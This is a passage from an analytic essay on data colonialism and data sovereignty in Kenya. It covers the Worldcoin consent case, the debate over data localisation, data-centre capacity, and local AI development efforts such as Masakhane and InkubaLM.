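In The Star's *African tech startups take aim at AI ‘colonialism’* (2023), Pelonomi Moiloa, who heads the South African lab Lelapa AI, compares data to raw materials that outsiders can take, process and sell back to Africans. *Data was never free*, from the Nairobi policy institute ACTS, gives the example of a Ghanaian patient whose health data helps to shape a drug that Ghana cannot afford. This can happen without bad intentions, because a company with more computing power can get more out of the same data,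 earn more from it and buy still more computing power. Kenyans have also supplied cheap labour. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the most telling Kenyan case on consent. In 2023 Kenyans queued to have their irises scanned for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings. *Worldcoin saga turns spotlight on Kenya's data privacy challenges* (Bach, 2023) reports that a parliamentary committee found that the promoters had misled people, and that the company kept collecting data after the regulator told it to stop. Walubengo told Bach that most of those who queued were "largely driven by poverty". Two people who had their eyes scanned told her they did it out of interest or curiosity, but they knew little about what would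 happen to the scans.

The case also shows that Kenya had some power over the company. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, a peer-reviewed article, describes the company as operating in grey areas and complying only minimally with data protection rules. The High Court still ruled against it on 5 May 2025 and ordered it to erase the data (Kenya Law, 2025). The regulator later confirmed the erasure, according to Citizen Digital's *Worldcoin deletes data collected from Kenyans*.

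In *Data Divide*, Walubengo uses the word "colonisation" in an unusual way, mainly to object to companies hoarding data. He fairly presents the platforms' defence that they took the risks and that nobody forces users to stay. He then accuses "local and global tech companies" alike of entrenching data colonisation by keeping their data to themselves, and he wants them to share more of it. Bitange Ndemo, who chaired the blockchain and AI taskforce, comes closer to the usual meaning in Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, where he and Marine Ragnet describe foreign companies' control over Kenyans' data as a threat to the country's autonomy.

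The colonial comparison needs care because copying an X-ray, unlike exporting gold, leaves the original in the country. Walubengo himself writes that people can share data without using it up. Kenyans lose privacy and a share of the profits, but contracts and privacy law can protect both without keeping the data in Kenya. The comparison also directs attention to foreigners, when a Kenyan operator may be withholding data a Kenyan startup needs, or the Kenyan state may be collecting too much, as many feared with the Huduma Namba.

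ACTS acknowledges a related criticism, that governments can use claims of sovereignty as a shield against their own citizens. Data sovereignty is the claim that a state or a people should control how data about them is stored, used and shared, so it matters which of the two has control. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, describes how the Chinese company Huawei promotes its data centres as a way for African countries to gain sovereignty. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, draws on research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can deepen dependence. Jili and Jani are probably the same researcher under different spellings, so their papers should not count as independent support.

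The two complaints lead to different policies. Africans should publish as much data as possible if the problem is that it is left out, but they should be more careful if the problem is that companies take it. Of GIZ's 180 datasets, 102 carry a licence that lets anyone, including a company in California, use them commercially in return for a credit. GIZ recommends licences such as NOODL, an African design under which users in developing countries get easier terms and richer users are expected to give something back. But NOODL does not appear in GIZ's table of the licences those datasets use. It is a promising compromise, but publishers have yet to adopt it widely, and somebody would have to detect and sue a foreign company that ignored it.

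### Keeping data in Kenya

Data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, is a blunter way to gain control. Governments have justified it on grounds of security, privacy and sovereignty, according to Afronomicslaw's *Data Localisation in Kenya* (2022). Kiiza's doctoral thesis on Kenya and Uganda, *Digital Colonialism?* (2026), argues for regulating cross-border data flows.

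Walubengo's undated essay *Data Localization* starts with the challenge to Kenya's 2017 presidential election. A lawyer told the Supreme Court that election data was unavailable because it was in a "French Cloud" and the French technicians were asleep. Walubengo thinks the lawyer misunderstood cloud computing, but he takes seriously the question of where a country's data is stored. Data about individuals adds up to a picture of a nation's habits and attitudes, which a hostile company or state could exploit.

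Walubengo believes the European Union made large technology companies keep its citizens' data in Europe, which gives governments a physical "kill-switch" if a company abuses the data. Asked whether Kenya should do the same, he answers "Yes and NO". Electricity for top-level data centres was not competitive in cost, quality or reliability, and forcing everyone to store data locally would hurt startups that rely on foreign cloud services. But he thinks it would be unwise to let strategic data go anywhere.

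This position is reasonable, but the comparison with the GDPR is weak. The GDPR restricts transfers of data out of Europe but does not generally require data to be stored there. A switch in Nairobi would also not affect copies elsewhere, and a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the server is abroad.

The costs he mentions are real. In *Data Localization*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, Medine calls data localization rules a "tax" on the poor. They may harm small economies most by cutting them off from international cloud services, which are more efficient and secure. CIPESA's *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa?* (2022) adds that the rules can undermine both civil and economic rights.

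Immaculate Kassait, then Kenya's Data Commissioner, explained in *Data Localization in the Cloud Computing Era* that early drafts of the country's regulations required local processing, but that after objections her office compromised and asked only for a copy in Kenya. *Kenya Pushes Mandatory Local Data Storage for Ride-Hailing and Booking Apps* (Sakwa, 2026) reports that new guidance applies this requirement to transport companies that process data "for the strategic interest of the state", which could include Uber and Bolt. Walubengo was a deputy commissioner in the same office by then, but he does not seem to have commented on the guidance publicly.

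A copy of the data on a Kenyan server could help an investigator or a court. But the company would still decide who sees it, so minibus operators would not get the route data that Walubengo wanted taxi companies to share. The company could also still train a model on another copy abroad. Localisation does little about the problem described in *Africa Left Behind*. The ODPC also favours moving data across borders, and its *Data without Borders* (2026) presents Kenya's privacy law as a way to attract investment and ease international transfers.

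### Computing power and skills

Even a country with plentiful data needs computers to train models on it. Africa has 2% of the world's data centres, but they are small. Its share of capacity is about 0.6%, according to Cassava Technologies' *Why local data infrastructure matters for Kenya’s digital future*. Cassava sells this kind of infrastructure, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage.

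Kenya's prospects are better than that figure suggests. D4D Hub's *Data Center Market Brief Kenya*, a guide for investors, says that renewable sources supply 80% of the power on the public grid and projects that the data centre market will grow almost fivefold. It rates the power supply as excellent, which is a more positive view than Walubengo's, but clean electricity can still be expensive or unreliable.

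Who owns the new centres will matter too. In 2024, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a large data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) asks how Kenya would protect sensitive national data on infrastructure under American and Emirati control. Technology companies launched what they call the country's first sovereign cloud in 2026, according to The Standard's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*. It gives ministries and banks an alternative, but they will still have to compare its price and reliability with those of the large foreign providers.

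In *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, published in Nature, Moorosi (2024) argues that AI for Africa should be developed in Africa. This goes further than Walubengo's call for partnerships, in which the foreign developer still builds the model. A local team is more likely to notice that the trader in Nakuru shares her phone, or that a supposed spelling mistake is ordinary Sheng, the slang of Nairobi. Africa has people who can do this work, though not many. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has published open-source work on more than 30 African languages, and Lelapa AI built a small language model, InkubaLM, to run where computing power is scarce. InkubaLM cannot compete with the leading chatbots, but it may be enough for a clinic or a small lender that needs one task done well.
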